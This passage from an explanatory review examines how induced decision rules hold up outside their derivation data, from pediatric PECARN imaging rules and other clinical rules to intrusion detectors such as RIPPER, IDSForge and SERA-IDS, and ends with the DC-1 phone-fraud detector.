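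The rule's result also depends on who examines the child. Ma (2025), in a summary of the study for emergency doctors, reports how often two clinicians agreed after examining the same child separately. For the abdominal rule, they agreed on 85% of 444 children, so for roughly one child in seven the result would have been different if the other clinician had applied the rule. For the head rules, they agreed on 76% of the younger children and 81% of the older ones. Some of this agreement is due to chance. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69 for the abdominal rule, 0.50 for the head rule in younger children and 0.57 in older ones. Ma also notes that all six departments belonged to major children's trauma centres. Doctors elsewhere see fewer injured children and may examine them less consistently.

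### Thirteen injuries out of thirteen

In October 2026, a hospital in Hong Kong reported even better figures for the abdominal rule. In *Validation of PECARN as a clinical decision rule for CT imaging of children with abdominal injuries*, Tsang, Fung and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to the hospital's records from 2000 to 2024 and found a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 97.2%. No other test of the rule comes close to that specificity. A Japanese study that they cite found 65.1%, and the large American studies found between 42% and 47%.

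The most likely explanation is that the records are incomplete. A doctor in a busy department may not write down a faint bruise or a single episode of vomiting, and a researcher who later reads the notes counts the finding as absent. The rule then appears to clear a child whom it would have flagged at the bedside. Badly injured children get a thorough examination and detailed notes, so missing records have little effect on sensitivity. Tsang and colleagues themselves say that missing documentation inflated the specificity.

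Poor notes are probably not the only explanation, though. The rule flagged 38 of the 458 children with complete data, or 8%, compared with 58% in the original study. Missing notes alone would explain that difference only if doctors had left out the relevant findings for about nine in ten of the uninjured children who had any. Many of the Hong Kong children may have had milder injuries. The article's list of the seven conditions also omits abdominal tenderness and separates the seat belt mark from other abdominal wall injuries. If the researchers applied the rule in that form, they left out one of its three most stable conditions.

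The article also overstates the specificity. Of the 38 flagged children, 25 had an abdominal scan, which showed a serious injury in 13. The article counts the other 12 as false alarms and divides 420 cleared children by 432. It leaves out another 13 false alarms, the flagged children who had no scan and turned out to be well. Including them lowers the specificity to 94.4%.

The abstract reports a validation on 200 patients and a specificity of 96.5%. The body of the article gives the number of patients as 483, including those with incomplete data, and does not explain the difference.

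The 100% sensitivity is based on only 13 injuries, so it establishes little about the rule's true sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is *s*, the chance that the rule finds any one injured child is *s*, and the chance that it finds all 13 is *s*¹³.

| True sensitivity | Chance of finding all 13 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 51% |
| 90% | 25% |
| 80% | 5.5% |
| 75.3% | 2.5% |
| 70% | 1.0% |

A rule that misses one injury in ten would still have a perfect record in a quarter of studies this size. The usual 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so its lower bound is the sensitivity at which a perfect record has a 2.5% chance:

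*s*¹³ = 0.025, so *s* = 0.025^(1/13) = 0.753

The Hong Kong result is therefore compatible with a rule that misses a quarter of serious injuries. The article prints a lower bound of 60.7%, but this method does not give that figure for 13 out of 13. A slightly different calculation gives it for six out of six, so it may be left over from an analysis with fewer injuries.

The same formula works for any study in which the rule misses no injuries, with that study's number of injuries in place of 13. *Validation of the PECARN clinical decision rule for children with minor head injuries*, a French study of 1,499 children, reports a sensitivity of 100% with a lower bound of 66.4%, which corresponds to only nine injuries.

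For the 145 injuries in the 2024 study of the abdominal rule, the formula gives a lower bound of 97.5%, and for the 42 injuries in children under two it gives 91.6%. The published bounds of 98.0% and 93.1% are a little higher because the study puts the whole 5% chance of error at the lower end. That is defensible when a result can't be above 100%, but the study uses the ordinary method for older children, so their bound is not quite comparable with the other two. Showing a sensitivity of at least 99% by the ordinary method would take 368 injuries without a miss, which at the 2024 study's base rate means enrolling about 19,000 children.

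These intervals account only for chance variation in which patients arrived, not for poor notes. A larger study with equally poor notes would give a narrower interval around a figure that is still wrong.

### How other rules fared away from home

When a laboratory finds bacteria in a child's blood sample, about half the time they come from the skin or the equipment, not the child's blood. Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children had an algorithm for telling the two apart. In *External validation of a decision rule for bacteremia vs contaminants in pediatric blood cultures*, D'amours-Gravel, Charvet and colleagues (2026) found that the algorithm caught every true infection when tested in Montreal but had a specificity of only 11%. It flagged 89 of every 100 contaminated samples, so following it would have spared hardly any child a needless return to hospital.

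Researchers in Montreal then induced a rule of their own, which flags a sample if at least one of four conditions holds:

- The bacteria have one of the more dangerous appearances under the microscope.
- They grow to a detectable level in less than 17 hours.
- The child has an implanted device, such as a catheter.
- The doctor suspects an infected bone or joint.

In Montreal, the research prototype had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 60%. D'amours-Gravel and colleagues tested it on records from Geneva, where it found 76 of 78 true infections (97.4%, interval 91.0 to 99.7%) and correctly identified 36 of 52 contaminated samples (69.2%).

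Both missed children had bacteria that took slightly too long to grow to meet the rule's cut-off, 17.7 hours in one case and 20.6 in the other. Raising the cut-off to 18 hours would have caught the first. The team calculated how the rule performs with cut-offs from 12 to 24 hours, and at 20 hours the specificity falls to 57.7%. But a cut-off chosen to suit the Geneva children would need testing somewhere else. Growth time can also vary with how quickly samples reach the laboratory, so this condition is the most likely to cause errors at a third hospital.

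The Falls Decision Rule also remained highly sensitive in a second country. Under the rule, people aged 65 or over who fall from standing height or from a chair or bed can go without a head scan if they meet four conditions: they did not hit their head, have no new abnormality on a neurological examination, remember the fall, and are not frail enough to need help with daily activities. Canadian researchers derived it from more than 4,000 patients, with a sensitivity of 98.6%. Kudu, Altun and colleagues (2025), in *Validating the falls decision rule*, then followed 800 patients at a hospital in Türkiye for 42 days. The rule flagged 48 of the 49 who had a serious bleed in the skull (98.0%, interval 89.2 to 100%). The patient it missed was taking two kinds of blood-thinning drug and had poor kidney function, neither of which is covered by the rule. A shorter version with only the first two conditions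 missed three patients.

Kudu and colleagues conclude that the rule could cut scans by about a third, because it cleared 240 of the 751 patients without a serious bleed. That is true for a hospital that scans everyone, but the doctors in the study used their own judgment and scanned 541 patients. If they had instead scanned exactly the 559 patients the rule flagged, they would have done 18 more scans.

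Despite the rule's success, bleeds can be hard to predict from whatever a hospital has on file. Stahl, Stüber and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Predictability of Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage from Routine Pre-CT Clinical Variables*, tried 1,224 combinations of learning algorithms and data preparation on the records of 2,250 older people who had fallen. The best 20 had AUROCs between 0.517 and 0.585 on held-out patients, barely better than guessing. One of them had reached 0.679 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the patients and tests on the rest. Part of that drop comes from picking the best of so many combinations, since some score well by chance.

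The difference is smaller than it looks, because a yes-or-no rule with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 32% has an AUROC of only 0.65. The study by Stahl and colleagues also included only patients who had been scanned, which left out the easiest cases, and it counted every bleed, however small. Even so, the Falls rule probably benefits from using frailty and memory of the fall. The 18 variables in the other study included age, blood tests and medication, but neither of these. A hospital that wants a better rule may gain more by having nurses record these two findings than by trying many more algorithms.

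### Whether patients are better off

Even a perfect validation doesn't show whether doctors will change what they do. Impact studies measure this, usually through cluster trials, which assign whole hospitals to use the rule or not. Researchers assign hospitals rather than individual patients because a doctor who has learned the rule would still know it when treating patients assigned to go without it.

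The Canadian C-Spine Rule, used to decide which alert adults need neck imaging after an accident, has had one of the most thorough tests. *Evaluation of the safety of C-spine clearance by paramedics* describes how researchers induced the rule by recursive partitioning from data on 8,924 patients, 151 of whom had an important neck injury. The rule identified all 151, with a specificity of 42.5%. In a prospective validation on 8,283 new patients, its sensitivity was 99%.

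Stiell, Clement and colleagues ran a field trial of the rule in 12 Canadian hospitals with 11,824 patients (*Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule*). They paired hospitals that ordered neck images at similar rates and randomly chose one of each pair to adopt the rule. Doctors at the chosen hospitals had an hour of teaching, pocket cards and posters. To order an image, they had to tick the rule's conditions on the request form or give a reason for overriding the rule.

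| Share of patients who had a neck image | Year before | Year after | Following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six hospitals with the rule | 61.7% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Six hospitals without it | 52.8% | 58.9% | 61.7% |

Imaging fell at all six hospitals that used the rule and rose at all six that did not. The difference between the two changes was 14.5 percentage points. A study without control hospitals would have shown a drop of only 8.4 points, because it would not have accounted for the rise in imaging without the rule.

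The pairing was imperfect, and the hospitals with the rule started out with more imaging. Unusually high rates often fall back towards the average anyway, which could account for some of the drop. That would not explain why these hospitals finished below the others, or why the gap widened the following year, after the researchers had removed the forms and reminders.

No patient went home with a missed fracture. But only 23 patients in the hospitals using the rule had an important injury that year and enough information to apply it, so the lower bound for its sensitivity there is 85%. The evidence that the rule is safe comes more from the earlier studies, in which it found 99.7% of 380 injuries overall. The trial also measured how well ordinary doctors apply the rule, which validations seldom do. They interpreted it correctly for 82.9% of the patients whose forms they completed. Their most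 common mistake was to call an accident dangerous when it did not meet the rule's definition.

PECARN's head rules have had a weaker test, with a less encouraging result. In a field trial at 13 American emergency departments between 2011 and 2014, most departments had the rules built into their electronic patient records, so doctors saw each child's risk and a recommendation about scanning. The departments were not assigned at random, and only two served as controls. Among children at very low risk, scanning fell by 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points at two of the four children's departments with the software. At the other two it fell by 0.8 to 1.5 points, which could be chance. The general departments with the software showed no consistent fall. At the general department without it, scanning fell from 7.1% to 2.6%, more than at any of the four children's departments with the software.

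The effect was modest partly because there were few scans left to cut. The general departments with the software were already scanning only 2 to 4% of the very-low-risk children, whereas more than 60% of the Canadian patients had been getting neck images. NEJM Journal Watch suggests that the rule can also prompt scans for children with a single minor risk factor, whom a doctor might otherwise have watched for a few hours. This is the misreading that would have added 1,800 scans in the original study of the abdominal rule.

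A hospital in Beirut adopted the head rules at the end of 2013. *Does implementation of the PECARN rules for minor head trauma improve patient-centered outcomes* compares the hospital's records from before and after, and reports that the share of children scanned fell from 21.6% to 18.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly all of the change was in children under two, where the rate fell from 25.2% to 16.5%. Among older children it barely changed, from 20.0% to 19.6%. The study had no control hospital, so the fall among the youngest could have other causes, such as growing concern about radiation.

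Across the United States, scanning for closed head injuries in children had not changed by 2018, nine years after PECARN published the head rules, according to another NEJM Journal Watch article. The article suggests this may be because most children with a head injury first see a doctor in a community hospital, while PECARN developed its rules largely with specialists in children's emergency care.

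## Intrusion detection: from benchmark accuracy to usable alarms

Even a small computer network can produce a million cases in a day, far more than the medical studies enrolled. Hardly any of them are attacks, and attackers keep finding new methods. In the late 1990s, Wenke Lee and Salvatore Stolfo at Columbia University began applying induced rules to intrusion detection. They ran RIPPER on records of the requests programs make to the operating system and on records of connections between computers.

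Lee and Stolfo (1998), in *Data Mining Approaches for Intrusion Detection*, started with sendmail, a program that delivers email. Its requests to the operating system, known as system calls, follow regular sequences in normal use and different ones when an attacker exploits a flaw. Lee and Stolfo cut recordings of these calls into short sequences and labelled each sequence "normal" if it occurred in the recordings of normal use and "abnormal" if it did not.

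RIPPER produces rules only for the rarer class. By slightly changing the mix of training sequences, Lee and Stolfo could get either rules for normal behaviour, with "abnormal" as the default, or the reverse. The table gives the share of each recording that each version marked as abnormal.

| Recording | Rules describe normal behaviour | Rules describe attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use, held out | 1.0% | 0.2% |
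| New recordings of known attacks | 19.9 to 40.4% | 19.8 to 37.6% |
| Unknown attack "sm5x" | 17.7% | 5.0% |
| Unknown attack "sm565a" | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| Unknown attack "decode" (two recordings) | 4.4 and 4.7% | 2.5 and 3.1% |

Both versions recognised known attacks, but the rules for normal behaviour separated unknown attacks from normal use more clearly. The default rule classifies unfamiliar sequences, so a new attack stands out if the default is "abnormal". New but harmless behaviour stands out too, so this approach needs a nearly complete record of what is normal. The evidence is thin because it comes from one program and only four recordings of unknown attacks.

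Lee and Stolfo used RIPPER to learn rules that predict the service a normal network connection is using, such as email or file transfer, from the connection's other measurements. A wrong prediction was a sign of a possible intrusion. The first rules were wrong for 4.7% of normal incoming connections and for 6.8 to 13.7% of connections in three recordings that contained attacks. Without changing the learning algorithm, Lee and Stolfo then added measurements of the preceding 30 seconds, such as the number of failed connections. This lowered the error rate to 0.3% for normal connections and raised it to between 27 and 42% for the recordings with attacks, with only nine rules.

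### Turning an attack pattern into conditions

A SYN flood is an attack that sends a server many requests to open a connection and never completes them, until the server has no room for real visitors. One incomplete connection looks harmless, so a useful rule has to count several. Lee, Stolfo and Mok, in *Mining in a Data-flow Environment*, describe how a program can find out what to count:

1. Search recordings of the attack for events that often occur together. In this case, after two incomplete web connections to the same machine, a third followed within two seconds 93% of the time.
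2. Search normal traffic in the same way, and discard any attack pattern that also occurs there.
3. Turn each remaining pattern into new measurements. This one yields the number of connections to the same machine in the past two seconds, the share that use the same service, and the share left incomplete.
4. Add these measurements to every connection record and run RIPPER.

Lee, Stolfo and colleagues, in *Real Time Data Mining-based Intrusion Detection*, give the resulting rule:

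*If the past two seconds brought more than 4 connections to the same machine, and more than 75% of them used the same service, and more than 75% were incomplete, then predict a SYN flood.*

An analyst can read this rule and see how it might raise a false alarm. If a popular web server crashes, its visitors' unanswered requests may match all three conditions.

The procedure did not find everything. Some attackers probe a network only once a minute, which a two-second window misses, so the team also counted over the last 100 connections. Password guessing and similar break-ins often take place within a single connection and leave no frequent pattern, so the researchers used expert knowledge to design measurements by hand, such as the number of failed logins, which the induced rules could then use.

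The Columbia team entered its rules in a 1998 evaluation run for DARPA, the American defence research agency. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had simulated the network traffic of a military base, including attacks. The team trained on seven weeks of this traffic, about five million connections, and made predictions for another two weeks. The test data contained 38 types of attack, 14 of which did not occur in the training data. The team had three rule sets for different kinds of attack, containing 55, 26 and 8 rules.

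Lee and Fan, in *Mining System Audit Data*, report that induced rules had the best overall result in a comparison with hand-written systems, but still caught fewer than 70% of the attacks. The rules detected many of the new probes and many of the new attacks in which an ordinary user seizes full control of a machine, which Lee and Fan attribute to the limited variety of such attacks. The rules did much worse on new floods and new break-ins from outside, which exploited many different services. So the rules could recognise variations on an attack they had learned, but not necessarily a different way of doing the same damage.

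### Keeping up with live traffic

Lee and colleagues wrote that their first attempt to run the rules in real time, inside a commercial network monitor called Network Flight Recorder, "failed miserably". The program waited for each connection to end and then calculated statistics over all the recent ones. During a flood of connections, the calculations fell behind, and an attacker could use the delay to break in elsewhere.

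The team's solution was to calculate demanding measurements only when necessary. They trained four sets of rules, the first using only information from a connection's opening packets. The program accepts the matching rule's answer if that rule is precise enough, and otherwise moves on to the next set, which can use measurements that take more computation. This cut the average computation per connection by about 97%, and accuracy for most types of attack hardly changed. But Lee and Fan's results show that sensitivity to one rare attack, "rootkit", fell from 100% to 60%, and to another, "imap", from 100% to 83%. Rare attacks barely affect an average over millions of connections, so each type needs its own check after a change like this.

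By 2001 the project had a component called JUDGE, which evaluated rules in real time on data from a Network Flight Recorder sensor, and a program that translated RIPPER's rules into the monitor's language. In *Data Mining-based Intrusion Detectors*, Stolfo, Lee and colleagues (2001) explain that they relied on simulated traffic because they found it nearly impossible to persuade any organisation to share live data. The system was therefore a research prototype with working real-time parts, and its published detection rates came from simulations.

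### Ten attacks in a million connections

Suppose a network carries a million connections, ten of which are attacks, and a detector has a sensitivity of 99%. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless connections it flags, or 1 minus its specificity.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
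| 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

With base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, the calculation is:

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, raising the sensitivity from 99% to 100% raises the precision only from 0.98% to 0.99%. Nearly all the possible improvement comes from lowering the false-alarm rate *f*, which must fall to about the base rate of intrusions *b* times the sensitivity *s* before half the alarms are real.

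Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to a small organisation with a million log entries a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten entries. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, about two thirds of its alarms would be correct. At a rate of 0.1%, only about 2% would be. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach 0.001% and still catch at least half the intrusions. He acknowledged that his attack numbers were assumptions, but even with ten times as many intrusions, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would make five out of six alarms false.

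The number of false alarms also depends on the unit used to measure the false alarm rate. In Axelsson's example, a rate of 0.1% on a million log entries a day produces 1,000 false alarms. If the detector groups every ten entries into one event, the same rate produces 100. A product with a low rate per packet may therefore raise as many false alarms as one with a much higher rate per connection. Alarms per day is a more useful figure for the team that has to answer them.

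For the Columbia rules, Lee and Fan treat a false-alarm rate of up to 0.02% as acceptable. The two test weeks held about two million connections, so that rate allows up to 400 false alarms, or about 29 a day. Lee and Fan also cite an industry survey in which operators took an hour on average to investigate an alarm, so false alarms alone could take up to about 29 hours of work a day.

A second check can filter out false alarms. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones. Of the 10 true and 1,000 false alarms in the table's second row, about 9 true and 10 false alarms would remain, so almost half would be real. This works only if the second check uses different evidence from the first, because two checks that react to the same unusual but harmless behaviour will make the same mistakes.

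### Why benchmark scores transfer badly

Public test data contain a far higher proportion of attacks than normal network traffic does. *IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of six widely used datasets. Attacks make up about 20% of CIC-IDS2017, which contains five days of traffic from a simulated office, and about 98% of CICIoT2023. A program that called every connection in CICIoT2023 an attack would be about 98% accurate.

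The data can be unrealistic in other ways. John McHugh argued in 2000 that Lincoln Laboratory had never shown that its simulated background traffic resembled real traffic, especially in the oddities that set off false alarms. Lee and Fan declined to endorse the data as typical but used them because nothing comparable was available. Axelsson objected that the developers had received training data very similar to the test data, so the evaluation hardly tested whether their systems could avoid false alarms elsewhere. Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan later found that certain "time to live" values in the 1999 edition occurred only in attacks. One of the detectors that Jacobs and colleagues examined with Trustee wrongly relied on the same field.

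KDD Cup 99, for years the standard benchmark, consists of connection records made from the 1998 DARPA data, so it has those problems too. It also contains many duplicates, which Mahbod Tavallaee and colleagues found in 2009 made up about 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records. A flooding attack produces thousands of identical records, so classifying them correctly raises the score far more than detecting a break-in that appears only a few times.

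The CIC-IDS2017 dataset was meant to be more modern than earlier benchmarks, but Gints Engelen, Vera Rimmer and Wouter Joosen found errors in how its creators had generated the traffic, grouped it into connections and labelled it. Their 2021 correction rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the records. In one error, the software closed a connection too early and recorded the leftover packets as a new connection. A rule can score well on the dataset by recognising these leftover records, which a differently built monitor would never produce.

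Better data would solve only part of the problem. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that machine learning is good at finding activity similar to what it has already seen, but intrusion detection often requires finding something new. They added that errors have unusually serious consequences in this field, that normal traffic varies enormously, and that analysts need to know what an unusual connection means, not only that it is unusual. They advised researchers to keep a detector's task narrow. Newer systems are faster and present their explanations better, but researchers have made much less progress in showing that detectors work on real networks.

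### IDSForge: rules for normal traffic

IDSForge, a research prototype that Fu and colleagues published in October 2026, learns only from harmless connections. It keeps separate rules for each server, because the traffic to any one server is fairly steady. A neural network induces the rules, but every decision then comes from the rules alone.

The network describes each harmless connection by eight measurements and gives a range for each measurement that matters. In one example, a connection with 14 outgoing packets and an average packet length of 512 bytes produces the rule "average length 430 to 610 bytes, and 9 to 22 outgoing packets". If the ranges are too narrow, harmless variations set off alarms, and if they are too wide, attacks get through. Training therefore rewards narrow ranges that still contain many harmless connections. Without that reward, F1 on CIC-IDS2017 fell by 27.5 percentage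 points.

A compiler then replaces overlapping rules with a smaller set that accepts the same connections, and translates it for Suricata, a widely used detection engine. Each rule lets matching connections pass, and a default rule raises an alarm for all others. To explain an alarm, the program finds the nearest rule and lists the conditions that the connection violates. In the example above, a connection with 14 outgoing packets that average 60 bytes would violate only the condition on length.

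IDSForge can also update its rules as traffic changes. Analysts mark false alarms, and once the false-alarm rate for a server passes a threshold (1% in the experiments), the network trains again. It trains on the false alarms and on artificial connections generated from the existing rules, so IDSForge does not need to store old traffic. The compiler then adds the new rules to the old ones.

F1 ranged from 98.79% to 99.89% on the six datasets. The best competing method that also learned only from harmless traffic scored between 92.19% and 94.82%. But high scores are not rare on these data. In a preliminary comparison by Fu and colleagues, an ordinary decision tree trained on labelled attacks reached 99.4% on CIC-IDS2017 with the same eight measurements.

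A test that varies which days are used for training is more informative. Trained only on Monday's harmless traffic, IDSForge had an F1 of 97.55% on a test set with attacks from the whole week. Two detectors trained on labelled attacks reached only 78.57% and 63.29% when their training data ended on Tuesday, although they caught up when trained on the full week. This agrees with the sendmail experiment, in which rules for normal behaviour worked better against unknown attacks.

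IDSForge also avoids the delays that caused Columbia's first live version to fail. When the team replayed recorded traffic through Suricata, IDSForge handled 7.8 gigabits per second and added a median of 3.1 microseconds per packet. Compiling the 15,850 rules for CIC-IDS2017 took 0.8 seconds.

The number of false alarms remains a problem. Attacks made up half of the test sets used to calculate the F1 scores. On CIC-IDS2017, IDSForge had a sensitivity of 99.64% and a specificity of 99.66%. With ten attacks in a million connections, the same detector would raise about 3,400 false alarms along with the 10 real ones. Its precision would be 0.3%, and its F1 would fall from 99.65% to about 0.6%. Its specificity on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 was better, at 99.90%, but at that rate it would still raise about 1,000 false alarms in the same million connections.

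Scores were 0.69 to 2.11 percentage points lower inside Suricata because the engine calculates the measurements while a connection is still in progress. The lowest F1 was just above 97.5%, which corresponds to roughly 25,000 false alarms per million harmless connections if the errors were split evenly between missed attacks and false alarms. A real network might produce fewer or more because its harmless traffic will differ from the benchmark's.

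### Can anyone audit 15,850 rules?

Fu and colleagues say that operators can audit, edit or remove each rule. IDSForge is easier to audit in one important respect than a black box with an explanation attached. The rules that raise an alarm are also its explanation, so the explanation always matches the decision. When the team used other methods to extract rules from a neural network, even the best method gave a different result from the network on 5 to 7% of connections. IDSForge's rules also have no negative overlaps, because they all predict "harmless".

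An analyst cannot learn much about the system from one rule, however, because a connection passes if any rule for its server accepts it. Disabling a suspicious rule does not block connections that another rule also accepts. To find out whether a certain kind of connection can get through, the analyst has to search all of the server's rules, which a program can do easily. Judging whether all the ranges in those rules are reasonable is harder, because the network learned the 610-byte limit from past traffic, not from a reason that somebody could check.

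Sommer and Paxson described a limit of these explanations, which can show how a connection differs from normal traffic but not whether it is an attack. For example, "average packet length below 430 bytes" could fit an attack or a new app. The SYN flood rule from Columbia describes normal traffic less exactly, but it identifies the attack, which helps an analyst decide what to do next.

Updates create a further risk because automatic ones can only widen what the rules allow. Fu and colleagues prove that a connection accepted before an update remains accepted afterwards, and present this as protection against forgetting. But if an analyst wrongly marks an attack as a false alarm, IDSForge may learn to accept that attack until someone removes the responsible rules. It likewise keeps accepting traffic from an application that the organisation has stopped using. As IDSForge learned from more days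 of CIC-IDS2017, the average normalised volume of its rules grew from 0.12 to 0.68, and five days are too few to show where that growth would stop.

An attacker might cause such a mistake on purpose by sending connections that look just harmless enough for an analyst to approve. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on trustworthy feedback and leave protection against manipulation to future work. They also plan to study attackers who imitate the rules. Their mathematics shows that the distance to the nearest rule is exactly how far an attacker must change the measurements to escape detection, so anyone who steals the rules can calculate the change needed.

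Single decisions are therefore auditable, and a team could keep a reliable record of why each alarm occurred. Auditing the rule set as a whole would require someone to record who approved each widening of a rule and to replay known attacks regularly to see whether any now pass undetected.

### SERA-IDS: a language model that writes rules from mistakes

*SERA-IDS* (Islam and Dina, October 2026) describes another research prototype. A small language model, Llama 3.1, classifies training connections, and whenever it misclassifies one, a program built on the same model writes a rule meant to prevent the mistake. The rule contains a short description of the behaviour, the correct class, the class the model wrongly chose, and a set of conditions.

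The cut-offs come from the one misclassified connection. If its duration is below the median for the data, the rule requires a duration no longer than that connection's. If it is at or above the median, the rule requires one at least as long. The cut-off is therefore a value that happened to occur in a single case, whereas RIPPER chooses one that separates two classes well.

The program decides whether to add a rule to the library using four scores between 0 and 1. Three resemble what outside security services provide, such as a reputation score for a suspicious address. The fourth is based on comparing the rule's description with descriptions of known attack techniques. The program multiplies the average score by the share of scores that are at least 0.5, and admits the rule if the result is at least 0.80. A rule therefore needs all four scores to be at least 0.5, because one lower score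 reduces the share to 0.75 and keeps the result below 0.80.

The gate admitted 7,326 of 7,382 candidates on one dataset and 10,664 of 13,707 on the other, so it is less strict than it sounds. The outside evidence was also simulated, with scores from an offline testbed instead of real services. More importantly, none of the four scores measures how often the rule is right about other connections. A check on held-out cases, like the one AgentScore uses for medical checklists, would test this more directly.

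To classify a new connection, the system retrieves up to five rules for different classes and checks which of their conditions hold. It passes the rules and the results of this check to a language model, which makes the final decision and may go against the rules. An analyst can read the rules the model received, but they do not determine the answer as a matching IDSForge rule does.

With the library, macro F1 for three language models rose from a very low 2–12% to 69.5–87.7%. The comparison included only other ways of using language models, so it does not show whether SERA-IDS is better than RIPPER or a decision tree trained on the same 50,000 connections. Phi-4, one of the three, had a macro precision of only 54% on one dataset. The two faster models took just under 0.4 seconds per connection, so a million connections would take more than four days on the same hardware. Islam and Dina suggest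 using the system on connections that a faster detector has already flagged. This would also raise the base rate of attacks, but their test sets were sampled equally from each class where possible, so they do not show how well the system would perform on flagged connections.

### Testing, tuning and retiring rules

Many security teams still rely on hand-written rules that recognise known attacks. For *Alert Alchemy* (2023), Mathew Vermeer and colleagues interviewed 17 professionals about how their organisations create and manage such rules. What teams did with a rule was strongly influenced by how specific it was and how many alerts and false alarms it produced. Vermeer and colleagues recommend more specific rules and a defined way for analysts to report problems to the people who write the rules. The second recommendation applies equally to induced rules, because an analyst who repeatedly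 dismisses the same false alarm has information that the rule's developer needs.

A team can easily measure false alarms before a rule goes live by running it silently on current traffic and counting what it would have flagged. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.001%, by the method used for the PECARN rules, takes about 369,000 harmless connections with no alarms. A network with a million connections a day carries that many in about nine hours. But nine hours on a Tuesday will not include the weekend backup or the monthly payroll run, so it makes sense to continue the test for several weeks even after reaching that count.

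Sensitivity is much harder to measure because real attacks are rare and nobody knows how many the current rules miss. To estimate it, teams can replay recorded attacks or stage new ones, preferably with variations like the closed connections that defeated the Heartbleed detector.

Retraining the whole model when a new attack appears may take too long. As a temporary solution, the Columbia project tested a small additional classifier that learns only the new attack and examines connections that the main rules classify as abnormal. Stolfo and colleagues report that training it was about 150 times faster than retraining the whole model, with comparable accuracy on simulated data. The team can replace it when a full new model is ready, but without a planned replacement date, such additions tend to accumulate.

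Whether to retire a rule depends on how much harm the attack it targets could do, as well as on how many of its alarms were real. If a rule has raised 300 alarms and none was real, its true precision could still be as high as 1.2%, the upper end of the 95% interval. At that precision and an hour per alarm, the team would spend about 80 hours for each attack it found. That may be worthwhile if the attack could shut down a hospital, but not if it only defaces a web page. Adding a condition that excludes the usual false alarms is often better than deleting the rule, as long as the team then replays the attack to check that the rule still catches it.

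A rule that never raises an alarm takes up no analyst time, and it may be silent only because nobody has tried the attack. A stronger reason to remove it is that the organisation no longer runs the software it protects. Removing outdated rules is more urgent in IDSForge, because its rules permit traffic. On the day a team shuts down a service, it should remove the rules that allowed the service's connections, since an attacker could otherwise use them to avoid raising an alarm.

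## Fraud detection: keeping rules valid when behaviour changes

Mobile phones in the 1990s broadcast their identification numbers without encryption. Thieves could pick up the numbers with fairly cheap equipment and program them into another phone, and the phone company billed the real customer for the thief's calls. In *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, Fawcett and Provost (1997) describe DC-1, a system they built at the phone company NYNEX to detect these cloned phones. It can learn new rules when thieves change their habits.

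Rules about single calls worked poorly because a call that is normal for one customer can be alarming for another. Suppose half the customers live in New York and half in Los Angeles, and thieves use each group's numbers in the other city. Across all calls, the city then gives no hint of fraud, although it would give the thief away on any one account. DC-1 therefore compares each customer with their own past:

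1. **Find signs of fraud within each account.** A rule learner compares the account's fraudulent calls with its legitimate ones. One account might yield "if the call is at night and from the Bronx, predict fraud", with an estimated precision of 89% on that account.
2. **Keep the rules that recur.** Many rules describe a single episode, such as Saturday calls of under 47 seconds from one town. DC-1 found 3,630 rules that applied to at least two accounts, and kept the 99 most widely shared ones that it needed to cover the accounts.
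3. **Turn each rule into monitors.** A monitor first watches 30 days of fraud-free calls to learn what is normal for the customer. If someone averages five minutes a night from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two, then 15 minutes scores (15 − 5)/2 = 5. A customer who lives in the Bronx would have a higher average and get a lower score for the same calls. Another kind of monitor reports any day with more matching calls than the busiest day in the first 30.
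4. **Combine the monitors.** The 99 rules produced 198 monitors, of which DC-1 kept 11. It learned a weight for each and raises an alarm when the weighted sum passes a threshold.

The induced rules are easy to read, but no single rule decides a case. To explain an alarm, an analyst also needs the monitors' scores and weights.

The data covered four months of calls in the New York area. DC-1 learned its rules from 879 accounts with more than 500,000 calls, and Fawcett and Provost used about 3,600 accounts for the later steps. Some of the first rules were suspiciously accurate. For example, a transmitter number of zero was a strong sign of fraud because refunding a customer sometimes erased that field. Fawcett and Provost found five or six such values by asking the people who ran the database, and removed the affected records.

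### From "nearly as well" to "better"

Each test used 5,000 account-days (each being one customer's calls on one day), 20% of which included fraud. Fawcett and Provost put the cost of a false alarm at $5 of an analyst's time and the cost of missed fraud at $0.40 a minute. They set each detector's threshold to minimise cost on the training data and averaged the results of ten runs.

| Detector | Cost | Accuracy at that threshold |
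|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every account every day | $20,000 | 20% |
| No alarms | $18,111 | 80% |
| Overlapping calls and impossible journeys | $17,578 | 82% |
| Best single DC-1 monitor (evening calls) | $7,940 | 85% |
| Unusually high usage | $6,938 | 85% |
| Thirteen hand-made methods combined | $6,557 | 88% |
| DC-1 | $5,403 | 91% |
| DC-1 and the hand-made methods | $5,078 | 91% |

DC-1 cost 18% less than the hand-made methods and took hours of computing time to build, while those methods had taken several person-months. Two large rule sets learned from all customers' calls together cost about $8,600 each, even after Fawcett and Provost adjusted the rules' output to each customer's normal behaviour. That supports the decision to learn rules within individual accounts first.

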